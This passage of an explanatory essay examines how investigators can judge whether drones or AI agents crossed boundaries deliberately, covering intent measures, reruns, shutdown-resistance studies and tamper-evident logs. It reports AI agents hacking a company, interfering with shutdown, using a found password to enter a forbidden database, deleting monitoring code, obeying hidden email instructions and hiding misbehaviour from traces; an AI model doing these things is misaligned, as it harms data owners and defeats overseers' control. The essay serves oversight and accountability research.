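No government will let a rival inspect the code that steers its drones, either. Horowitz and Scharre reply that the rules should be about how a drone behaves, which outsiders can see. That would make compliance possible to check, but Horowitz warns in his 2026 article that sharing what went wrong might help a rival build more reliable weapons. He would start by sharing methods that improve safety without improving performance, like the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but admits that it is unclear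 how this would work for AI.

Hotlines fail if nobody uses them. Indian officials reportedly made no call on theirs in 2022, and CNAS writes that China seems to treat military contacts as a reward for friendlier American behaviour, so it may cut them off when relations are worst. Regular tests are a partial remedy, and the 1989 agreement required them for its radio channels. Suppose officials answer 95% of test calls, and a government with something to hide would ignore 30% of calls during an incident. A guilty government is then six times as likely as an innocent one to leave a call unanswered. If most calls go unanswered anyway, with innocent governments missing 70% and guilty ones 80%, a guilty government is only 1.1 times as likely to miss one.

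## Whether an AI agent meant to cross a boundary

A person usually chooses a drone's route, so whether it was meant to cross a border depends on what people intended. An AI agent is given a goal and chooses its own steps, so it can do things that nobody at the company running it intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and describes how the agents coordinated it on a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned.

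If nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, the company was at worst reckless. But the agents took coordinated steps against one target over several days, which doesn't look accidental. An investigator therefore has to establish separately what the people intended and what the agents' actions were directed at.

Whether an AI agent meant to cross a boundary affects the remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* imagines a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps only trying to make a program run faster, it may be enough to block destructive actions until a user approves them. If the model was working against its overseers, the company needs stronger and more expensive protection. A company may also have to act before it knows which explanation is right. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some of its work after a research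 model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### What "intent" can mean for software

An investigator can define intent as a pattern in what an agent does and would have done, without settling whether an AI model has a mind. The agent described earlier had a program to repair and opened the customer database with a password it found. If it would have left the database alone had the same records been in a permitted folder, then it opened the database to get the records. This is a claim about behaviour, so anyone who can run the agent again can test it.

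Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, expressed this idea mathematically. They describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to the effects of its actions and by a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each result is. An agent intends an action if it had an alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility. To find out which outcomes it was acting for, take the action *a* that it chose and hold an outcome *O* fixed at the value *a* would give it, whatever the agent does. The agent acted to affect *O* if some alternative *a*′ is now at least as good:

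E[utility of *a*] ≤ E[utility of *a*′, with *O* as *a* would have made it]

*O* may be a group of outcomes, but it must be the smallest group that passes this test, which keeps side effects out.

Suppose an agent gains 10 utility from having the records, loses 1 to the effort of opening the database, and is indifferent to the alarm that opening it sets off. Opening the database scores 9 and doing nothing scores 0. If the agent would get the records anyway, doing nothing would score 10 and be the better choice, so the agent opened the database to get them. If the alarm would ring anyway, doing nothing would still score 0 and opening the database would still be better, so the alarm was a side effect.

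The answer depends on which alternatives the investigator considers. If the alternative was giving up, the agent opened the database to finish the repair. But asking the user for the records would also have finished the repair, and compared with that, the agent opened the database only to save time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model.

Their measure of blameworthiness helps in judging the operator. It starts with how much the operator's choice raised the probability of the bad outcome, then reduces this if the alternative would have been costly. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of entering the database if the company leaves the password in the file and a 1% chance if the company removes it, a difference of 0.39. If removing the password costs 1 on a scale where the chosen maximum is 10, the company's blameworthiness is 0.39 × (10 − 1)/10, or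 about 0.35. The probabilities can be those the company should have known, so the measure covers carelessness as well as recklessness.

### Goals, means and forbidden places

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found that the 2018 definition can count an agent as intending something it can't influence. Their example is a recommendation program that earns a score when a user keeps watching, and automatically earns a high score if the user falls asleep with the app on. The older definition implies that the program intends the user to watch only in the case where the user is asleep. Under the newer definition, an agent intends an outcome only if it causes the outcome according to its own model of the world, and if another action would be just as good were the same outcome guaranteed.

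This definition also counts the means to a goal as intended. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and to work the machine. Likewise, an agent that opens a database to repair a program intends to open the database, even if the repair is harmless.

But intending to open the database is different from intending to break a rule. Ward and colleagues discuss a standard case from philosophy in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, an agent that never connected the database with the rule against opening it didn't intend to break the rule. An investigator can therefore conclude that an agent crossed a boundary deliberately only after finding that entry was its goal or a means to its goal, and that it had registered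 the place as off limits.

Observers who don't know the agent's utility function can use a version of the definition in which they guarantee the outcome and watch whether the agent changes its behaviour. Researchers did this with a program trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in front of the program, it still carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin had therefore not been its aim, although it would have seemed so in the original game.

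The two versions provably agree only for an agent that chooses the best action in every altered situation, and language models do this only roughly. The alteration can also change more than the investigator intended. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that contained dangerous instructions, and it did. When the user named the item the instructions were for and said they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user, but it is at least as likely that the added sentence made clear what the text was about.

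### A number between the least and the most

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare an agent with the best and worst that any agent could have done. Let *p* be the probability that the agent reaches a certain outcome from its current situation. Let *p*_max be the highest probability that any policy could achieve, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and let *p*_min be the lowest. The paper calls the following ratio the intention-quotient and writes it as *ρ*:

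*ρ* = (*p* − *p*_min) / (*p*_max − *p*_min)

The denominator is the scope of agency, *σ*, which measures how much the agent's choices could affect the outcome. If *σ* is close to zero, they could barely affect it, so *ρ* means little.

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of entering a restricted network while doing its job. A policy designed to get in would do so 90% of the time, and one designed to stay out would still enter 2% of the time. Then *σ* is 0.90 − 0.02, or 0.88, and *ρ* is (0.30 − 0.02)/0.88, or about 0.32. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues required *σ* to be at least 0.5. They treated a *ρ* of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour and 0.25 or less as evidence against it, so 0.32 would be inconclusive.

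The agent did far less than it could have to get in, but it was still 15 times as likely to enter as it needed to be. An agent that ignored the boundary and went wherever its task led might also score 0.32, as might an incompetent intruder. The score does not mean there is a 32% probability that the agent meant to enter.

The score also depends on which policies the investigator includes. If the investigator counts only policies that finish the job, even the most careful one might enter the network 25% of the time. The same agent would then score (0.30 − 0.25)/(0.90 − 0.25), or 0.08, which would be evidence against intent. Whether this comparison is fair depends on whether the agent could have stopped and asked for help.

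In the case study, a simulated car hit a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocked the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, too low to draw a conclusion. The researchers then varied the road, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. After 20 variations, the quotient was 0.86 and the scope of agency was 0.52, enough to count as evidence that the driving program was acting to hit the pedestrian. A second program had a quotient of 0.14, which was evidence against intent. A third program's quotient was still 0.53 after about a hundred scenarios, so the result was inconclusive.

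*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents the measure as a way to help assign responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. The measure requires a complete model of the surroundings. The simulated street alone had about 120,000 possible states, and nobody can list the states of the internet. For an AI agent, an investigator could estimate the three probabilities by running copies in a sealed test environment, some with the original instructions, some told to stay out and some told to get in. However, the copies told to stay out or get in may not reach the true minimum or maximum. The method also can't reveal what the agent believed, so it is presented as only incomplete evidence of intent.

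### Running the episode again

Nobody can fly a crashed drone through the same night's jamming again. An agent's instructions, files and tools are often easier to restore, and an investigator can then run the episode hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time. For the agent that opened the customer database, the tests could go like this:

1. **Repeat the episode unchanged.** A model's output is partly random, so one crossing doesn't show whether the agent crosses in 1% of runs or in 60%.
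2. **State the boundary clearly.** The new instruction forbids opening the database even if the repair then fails. If the crossings stop, the original instruction was probably unclear about what mattered more.
3. **Remove the benefit.** The investigator puts the same records in a permitted folder. If the agent now leaves the database alone, it had been after the records. If it still goes in, it had some other aim or was following a habit from training.
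4. **Check whether the agent registered the rule.** The investigator confirms that the rule was in the text the model received, then deletes it and runs the episode again. If the crossing rate stays the same, the rule had no effect, because the agent either missed it or disregarded it. Asking a copy, stopped just before the crossing, whether the database is off limits can help to tell which.

*Model Incrimination*, which tried out such investigations in six test environments, starts by listing possible explanations, since a worrying action can come from simple confusion. The true cause may be one that nobody would think of first. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b",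 the model made the error in only one of 30. The original names had apparently misled it. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs one or two dollars.

### Confusion or self-preservation?

A team at Google DeepMind used reruns to explain a more alarming behaviour. Palisade Research, an American group that studies AI risks, had reported that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism when it threatened to interrupt a series of maths problems. This could be a sign of a drive to survive, or the models might not have known whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports what Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 1,000 runs of each of several versions:

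| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| The instructions don't mention a shutdown in advance | 7% |
| The model must comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

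The 7% overstates the problem because the team counted any delay as a failure, even if the model only looked around first. The last two rows are the most informative because a model trying to survive should have resisted most when it faced replacement, and should have resisted even after finishing its task. The tested model did neither, which fits confusion about priorities much better than a drive to survive. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

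By Ward and colleagues' definition, the interference could still be intentional, as a means of finishing the maths problems. The confusion was about which instruction the user cared about more. One reader of the post objected that the clearer instruction may have outweighed the model's reasons for resisting without removing them. That is a fair concern about future behaviour, because developers can't write a special instruction for every situation. But it doesn't restore the evidence for a survival drive, since the goal of finishing the task already explains the results.

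A perfect score over 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million tasks. The effectiveness of clear instructions also varies. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The models differed substantially, and they were less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

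An AI agent could read and understand a rule but still cross a boundary because it mistakes a real system for an exercise. In 33% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In the version that told it to comply, the figure was 89%, though there were far fewer failures.

In some tests it isn't clear that the agent did anything wrong. *Propensity Inference* (2026) describes a test in which a model learns that its parent company may be spying on a competitor, and someone claiming to be from the US Department of Justice asks about it. The researchers counted telling this person about the suspected spying as unsanctioned behaviour, but acknowledged that a well-meaning model might do so.

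### The lesson of the chimpanzees

In the 1970s several researchers believed they had taught apes to use sign language. One of them, Herb Terrace, then reviewed hours of video of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see similar mistakes in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They leave open whether AI can scheme, but argue that researchers rely on anecdotes, omit control conditions, don't say clearly what would count as scheming, and use words such as "pretending" that the results don't justify.

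In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to get past a test that keeps out bots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a study of AI cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, so a merely bad move could count as one.

Summerfield and colleagues also suggest testing whether a result depends on an alarming story. A model that gets contradictory instructions about a shutdown may waver between them, but it might waver just as much if the instructions were about which dessert to choose. An investigator could likewise replace the database with something harmless that the instructions also forbid the agent to enter. If the agent enters both equally often, it has a general problem with following rules, and there is no reason to suspect a special interest in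 customer data.

Google DeepMind's last version, which removed the conflict between the two instructions, is the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. The critique also applies to the fourth rerun test. If a copy can say when asked that the database is off limits, this shows that the model can work out the rule, but not that the rule affected what the agent did when it entered the database.

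Evidence from a real break-in, such as the one at Hugging Face, doesn't depend on a contrived story, but investigators can still choose the most striking quotations. METR's diagram of how an agent joined the attack quotes three different agents. Such quotations illustrate one way an agent could come to join, but investigators would need a count to show how many agents joined that way. If the agents had all read the same message board, the fact that many of them did the same thing is also weaker evidence than it seems.

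### Can the agent explain itself?

Many AI models write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work out what to do, and investigators can read it. The trace may leave out the real cause. Summerfield and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers slipped a hint about the answer into a test question. The hint often changed the model's answer, but the trace mentioned relying on it in only 20–30% of cases. (A later passage in the article turns the figure round, apparently by mistake.)

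A trace that states a forbidden aim is therefore much stronger evidence than one that doesn't. Suppose an agent that knowingly broke a rule says so in its trace 25% of the time, and an agent that misunderstood the rule writes something that reads like an admission 1% of the time. An admission is then 25 times as likely from an agent that knew as from one that misunderstood. A trace without an admission is only 1.3 times as likely from an agent that misunderstood as from one that knew, so it is weak evidence that the agent misunderstood.

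Asking the agent afterwards is not much better. Karvonen and colleagues tested how accurately a large model, Qwen3.5-397B, could tell whether a planted hint had caused its answer. It was right 59% of the time, and 68% after they trained it to explain its own behaviour. A different model that read only the transcript was right 64% of the time. The same training did not help a much smaller model.

The researchers also tested whether a model knows anything about itself that an outsider can't learn. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. For each model, the other's predictions were as accurate as its own. Earlier studies disagree on this point, and larger models may differ, but for now an agent's account of its motives deserves about as much trust as a well-informed guess.

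Three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features didn't help either. An AI model that used them predicted the effect of a change no better than one that had only the transcript. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of the cases where there was a link to find. The same kinds of tools had worked on models that researchers had trained to hide something, which may be an easier problem.

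These experiments dealt mostly with odd answers in ordinary conversations, where rerunning an edited prompt shows whether the edit changes the behaviour. Even then, the full cause can remain uncertain, and Karvonen and colleagues expect many of their explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete. An investigator looking into a crossing can treat the agent's account as a hypothesis to test. If the agent says it opened the database because it thought the rule had expired, the investigator can add a sentence to the prompt saying that the rule is still in force, then rerun it to see whether the agent stays out.

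### The model's record

If an investigator can't rerun the episode, the model's general record matters more. The thirteen models in the shutdown trials differed substantially in how often they resisted, so an average rate for all AI agents could mislead. Suppose one model cheats on 1% of its tasks and another on 60% (both figures are invented), and the investigator finds a clue that is three times as likely if the agent cheated as if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of cheating rises to about 3% for the first model and 82% for the second.

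A low rate of cheating in tests is a reason to start with low suspicion, but it can't rule out that a particular crossing was deliberate. Cheating on a task differs from entering a forbidden system, and a model may behave differently in a company's network than in tests. Anthropic wrote in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that the most worrying behaviour remains hard to identify reliably before release.

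## What drones and AI agents should record

Rerunning an agent or reconstructing a drone's flight depends on the records made at the time. Rules already specify what airliners, cars and some AI systems must record, but the people who wrote those rules wanted to explain accidents and had little reason to think about borders.

### Existing recorder rules

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. Modern ones store more than 1,000 values (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, 2022). These include the heading, speed and height selected on the autopilot, so investigators can compare what the crew asked for with what the aircraft did. Investigators used Flight 007's recorders in this way to find that it had held a constant heading. International rules require recorders to keep at least the last 25 hours of flight data.

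UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers software that keeps a passenger car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The car must log when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or fails badly. Each entry includes the date, a time accurate to one second and any applicable reason, such as an unfastened seat belt. The system can't start unless the recorder is working. A drone could have the same restriction, but its log would also need to include its position, which the car's entries don't.

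In June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules for fully automated driving that require a data store, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the car would record when it leaves its approved conditions and how it responds. This is the closest civilian rules come to recording a boundary crossing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the car also stores detailed measurements around a collision, and a draft from spring 2026 added camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after.

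These recorders mostly capture what a machine did. In 2017 the British roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" that would also record why. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as storing the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning, so that investigators can find out why it made a wrong decision. The 2022 draft standard applies the idea to social robots, which interact with people. It has fields for each motor's commanded and actual positions, which together show any deviation, and an optional field for the robot's decisions and reasons.

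IEEE 7001, a standard from an international engineering association, makes reasons part of a scale. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, set out the levels for accident investigators, each of which includes the ones before it:

1. The robot records the situation around it before and during an accident.
2. It logs sensor readings, user commands and its own movements, with times.
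3. The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions.
4. The log includes the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers supply tools for visualising the log.

The hospital cleaning robot in their invented example needs only level 3 because it has few behaviours. By the same reasoning, level 3 would be enough for a drone that only follows waypoints, but an AI agent that chooses its own steps needs level 4.

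Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products, they start in August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An agent that repairs ordinary software isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 12 would not cover it.

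None of these rules requires armed forces to record anything. The rules on flight recorders apply only to civil aircraft, though many air forces fit recorders under their own rules. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the UN driving rules cover road vehicles. IEEE 7001 defines autonomous systems broadly enough to include a military drone, but the standard is voluntary.

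### A record of the deviation

To tell the four kinds of crossing apart, a record needs at least eight fields.

| Field | What it helps to confirm or rule out |
|---|---|
| The instruction, who issued it and what they knew of the risks | A target across the border points to a deliberate crossing. An ignored warning points to a reckless one. |
| The boundary as the system understood it | A missing or outdated boundary points to an accident. A correct one rules out that explanation. |
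| Sensed position or state, with its uncertainty | Sensors that disagree point to spoofing or a fault. Steadily growing uncertainty points to drift. |
| Options considered | A safer option that the system passed over suggests a choice rather than a breakdown. |
| Action taken | An action that matches the instruction rules out a deviation. A command that the machine didn't carry out points to damage. |
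| When somebody or something noticed the deviation | A late discovery can explain why the system carried on. |
| What was done to correct it | A prompt return fits an accident or interference. Carrying on after the discovery counts against both, unless nobody could intervene. |
| Who was told, and when | An early warning supports innocence. A warning that got stuck on the way can explain an owner's silence. |

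In the Farsi Island affair, the last field would have shown whether the warning about the patrol boats reached anyone beyond the sailor who logged it.

The first field has to include what the planners knew, since that is all that separates a reckless crossing from an accidental one.

An AI agent's record needs more text and fewer measurements than a drone's. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into three groups: system factors, which come from training and design; contextual factors, which come from the task, the tools and the information the agent meets; and cognitive errors, which are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The paper recommends storing every input and output of the model and of the software around it, including the reasoning trace. Developers should also keep the exact model version and settings,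 and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, so that the run can be repeated.

Without such records, investigators may not be able to tell why an AI agent crossed a boundary. EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for its user's requests or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Either way, a third party induced the crossing, but a model that knowingly obeys an attacker has a more serious defect. To determine which happened, investigators would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning trace.

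*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that an incident report should describe the agent's whole trajectory, not just the moment of entry, and include its messages, its reasoning and the systems connected to it. It warns that manipulated text may disappear before anyone investigates. It also recommends tamper-resistant records of changes to an agent's memory. Messages between agents should be recorded too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they coordinated on a shared message board, so one agent's log would have shown only part of the plan.

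### A drone under spoofing

Suppose a reconnaissance drone is flying due north at 50 metres per second, 12 kilometres east of a border that also runs north. At 02:10 a transmitter begins to shift the drone's computed position eastwards by five metres per second. The autopilot corrects by drifting west at the same speed, and the drone crosses the border 40 minutes later. Its record, with invented entries, might look like this:

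| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Captain B., 23:40: fly due north and photograph the railway. Briefing listed no interference on the route. |
| Boundary | Border map of 1 March. Stay at least 10 km east of the line. |
| Position at 02:50 | Satellite: 12.0 km east of the border, give or take 10 m. Inertial: 0.2 km east, give or take 1.5 km. |
| Options considered | Trust the satellite position or switch to inertial sensors. Software chose the satellite position because the signal was strong. |
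| Action taken | From 02:10, headed 6 degrees west of north to hold a computed track due north. |
| Noticed | 02:53, by the software, after the two positions had differed by over 10 km for ten minutes. |
| Correction | Ignored satellite signals, turned east and left at about 02:55. |
| Told | Operator at 02:53 by radio. Neighbour's air force at 02:58 by telephone. |

At 02:50 the two positions are 11.8 kilometres apart, almost eight times the likely error of the inertial sensors, so ordinary drift is unlikely to explain the gap. If the recorder had stored only the autopilot's final estimate, the log would show a flight exactly along the railway.

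The heading is a useful clue, but wind could be an innocent explanation for it. In a five-metre-per-second wind from the west, a drone must point about six degrees west of north to fly due north, and in that case it was where the satellite signals placed it. The neighbour can check this against its own weather and radar data. If the air was calm, the drone was really moving west.

If the record is genuine, the crossing was probably unplanned, but it could still have been reckless. The captain's briefing listed no interference, but if the same unit had lost two drones on that route earlier in the week, somebody knew of the danger and left it out of the briefing.

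The example also shows a problem with recorders that save details only around a trigger. A trigger set to "within five kilometres of the border" would never have fired, because the computed position stayed 12 kilometres away. A drone therefore needs to record its separate sensor readings throughout the flight, even if only at a low rate.

### An agent that used a password it found

The agent described earlier had one program to repair, and it opened the customer database with a password from a file. Suppose its company kept this record:

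| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Engineer, 09:00: repair the rounding error in the invoice program. Company's standing rule: use only the test database. |
| Boundary | Model received the rule at 09:00. At 09:40 the agent's software replaced the conversation with a summary to save space. The summary omitted the rule. |
| State at 10:10 | Test database contains no invoice with the error. An old settings file contains a password for the customer database. Unknown: whether the agent may use it. |
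| Options considered | Ask the engineer, invent a test invoice or use the password (from the reasoning trace). |
| Action taken | 10:12: logged in to the customer database as "backup", read 340 records and changed none. |
| Noticed | 10:19, by the database's monitoring program, because the backup account normally works only at night. |
| Correction | 10:20: monitor closed the session. 10:31: administrator changed the password. |
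| Told | Engineer at 10:20. Data protection officer at 11:05. |

Without the second field, an investigator would see only that the agent had a clear rule at nine o'clock and broke it an hour later. The field shows that the rule was no longer in the text the model was working from, which supports an accident. Rerunning the agent with the rule restored would test this explanation. If the agent still enters the database, the missing rule doesn't fully explain the crossing.

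The company's conduct is a separate matter. If the company had changed nothing after earlier summaries also lost rules, the crossing was reckless on its part.

The source of the password also matters. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record whether an agent's credentials came from the user, the developer or an account the agent created itself. If the engineer had pasted the password into the conversation, the agent would have had some reason to think it was allowed to use it. Instead, the agent found the password in a file unrelated to the task.

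The options come from the reasoning trace, which can leave out the real cause, so they are only a starting point for tests. The number of records is much more reliable if it comes from the database. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) notes that both the company running an agent and the providers of its tools can keep logs. If the agent's log shows 40 records and the database's log shows 340, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

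### Making later changes visible

An owner who keeps a log can edit it after an incident. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function *H* turns any data into a short code, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find different data with the same code. Each new hash in the chain covers the latest record and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

A toy version shows how it works. Let *H* add the previous hash to the new record, square the sum, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Start with a hash of 10 and three records, the numbers 5, 8 and 3:

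- *h*₁ = remainder of (10 + 5)² = 31
- *h*₂ = remainder of (31 + 8)² = 66
- *h*₃ = remainder of (66 + 3)² = 8

If someone later changes the 5 to a 6, the three hashes become 62, 50 and 93. Anyone who wrote down the original final hash, 8, will notice. This toy function is easy to cheat, because also changing the second record from 8 to 74 brings the final hash back to 8. SHA-256, a widely used real function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody has published a practical way to find such a substitute.

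An owner who holds the only copy of the chain can change a record and recompute every hash after it, so someone else must periodically receive a recent hash. If a neutral office receives one every ten minutes, the owner can rewrite only the last ten minutes without being detected. The office should also accept only one chain per drone. Otherwise an owner could keep two logs, an accurate one and one falsified to look innocent, and decide later which to show.

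The chain proves that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the records since the outsider received the hash, but not that the records were true when they were made. In the spoofing example, an intact chain would preserve a false satellite position.

The draft standard for the ethical black box doesn't offer this protection. It gives each record a checksum, a code for detecting damaged data. But it specifies a non-cryptographic function, so a forger could alter a record and compute a matching code. The draft also lets new records overwrite the oldest when the memory is full. On a long flight, that could erase the record of when a drone first went astray.

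### A sealed copy of the route

A commitment fixes a piece of information in advance without revealing it. For a drone route it would work like this:

1. Before launch, the owner combines the drone's serial number, the planned route and a long random number, and computes the hash of all three.
2. The owner lodges the hash with a neutral party, which records the time.
3. If the drone crosses a border, the owner reveals the serial number, the route and the random number.
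4. The neighbour computes the hash and compares it with the one on file.

Without the random number, a neighbour could hash a million likely routes within seconds and look for a match.

If the hashes match, the owner had that route file before launch and has not changed it since. But the planner could have lodged a harmless route and loaded a different one into the drone, so the neighbour should compare the opened route with the one in the wreck's memory, if that survives. The serial number prevents the planner from lodging several routes for the same drone and opening the most innocent one.

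A commitment could be most useful for attack drones, whose warheads tend to destroy their memory. Russia could have shown whether the route of the drone that hit Galați ended at the port of Reni if it had lodged that route. But the scheme can help only an owner willing to acknowledge the drone, and Russia refused to admit that this one was Russian.

Lodging hundreds of hashes just before an attack would also warn of it. An army can avoid this by lodging a single hash every day, even when it launches nothing. To produce that hash, it hashes its routes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. To disclose one route out of 400, it reveals that route and nine hashes, and the other routes stay secret.

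No government is publicly known to lodge its drones' routes in this way, but the techniques are not new. Estonia has used linked hashes to protect official records, and arms-control researchers have proposed cryptographic commitments for declarations about nuclear warheads.

### Showing a log to a rival

A military log can reveal where a drone was launched, how good its sensors are and how it responds to jamming. Armies have good reason to fear losing such a log, as South Korean prosecutors argued in the case of the civilians' drones.

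Encryption reduces this danger. The drone carries a key that can only encrypt data, and the owner keeps the decryption key at home. Anyone who captures the wreck cannot read the file unless the owner helps. Encryption also hinders investigators, who have solved several cases by reading a wreck's memory without the owner's consent. Investigators could not have read the coordinates stored in the three drones found in South Korea in 2014 if North Korea had encrypted that data properly.

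An owner can also reveal only part of a log. If each record is hashed separately with its own random number, and the chain is built from those hashes, the owner of the spoofed drone could reveal the entries from 02:00 to 02:55 and supply only hashes for the rest. The neighbour could check that nothing in those 55 minutes was missing or altered, without learning where the drone took off. But the hidden part might contain an order to test the neighbour's radar. A trusted examiner could read the whole log and report only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether any waypoint lay across the border. In principle, the owner could answer that question without an examiner by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data.

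Rivals have exchanged sensitive technical data before. *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange details of the geography and geology of their nuclear test sites. Two later treaties, New START and one on medium-range missiles, provided for data exchanges twice a year. When New START broke down, Russia said it would still announce launches of long-range missiles under a 1988 agreement. These precedents are encouraging but limited, since both sides had agreed in advance on what to reveal and often had other ways to check it. A drone log would reveal how one operation worked, perhaps in the middle of a war.

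Prior agreement also makes a refusal more informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that states in a commitment scheme open the route after 90% of innocent crossings and 5% of deliberate ones. A refusal is then 9.5 times as likely after a deliberate crossing, and it raises a 20% probability of intent to about 70%. If planners learn to lodge false routes and open them after 60% of deliberate crossings, a refusal is only four times as likely after a deliberate crossing, and it raises the 20% to 50%. The neighbour therefore needs some way to check what was loaded into the drone.

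### Cost and privacy

Storing the measurements is cheap. A drone that saves 20 values of eight bytes each, ten times a second for five hours, produces about 29 megabytes, which fits on a small memory card. But a casing that survives an explosion may cost too much for a plywood decoy. Even for cars, the UN's working group had not settled the question of fire-resistant storage in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For cheap drones, it makes more sense to keep the route, the order and the risk briefing on the ground, where a crash can't destroy them.

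*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European association of car parts suppliers, warns that excessive data retention would raise storage costs and make vehicles more complex. This concern is reasonable for images, which take far more space than position data. AI agents that work from screenshots have a similar problem, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* lists efficient collection and storage as an open research problem. Companies can save money by keeping full logs for a short period and extending that period when, for example, an agent handles payments or reads material about weapons, as Ezell and colleagues suggest.

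Records that are kept only briefly can be gone before anyone discovers a break-in. Anthropic said that in 2025 it kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. If one of these customers discovers a break-in after two months, its own records may be the only ones left.

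Customers have a legitimate interest in deletion, because a log of everything an agent did for a person is close to a log of that person's life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use such logs for surveillance, and suggest giving each party only the detail it needs. A regulator might receive totals, a researcher might receive logs without names, and an investigator might receive one user's full record after an independent adjudicator has approved the request. If a hash chain covers a hash of each record, the company can delete a customer's data and keep the hash, and outsiders can still verify the other records.

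### Records written to look innocent

A commander can write "survey flight" on an order for a provocation, and a hash chain will preserve the false entry. An AI agent can likewise produce a reasonable-looking trace for a forbidden act, and developers may accidentally encourage this. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide its misbehaviour. A developer who wants to use traces as evidence therefore has a reason not to train models on how innocent their traces look.

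An agent with broad access might also change its log directly. The recorder should run on a system where the agent can add entries but not edit them. The ethical black box is similar in that data flow only from the robot to the recorder, and the recorder can't affect what the robot does.

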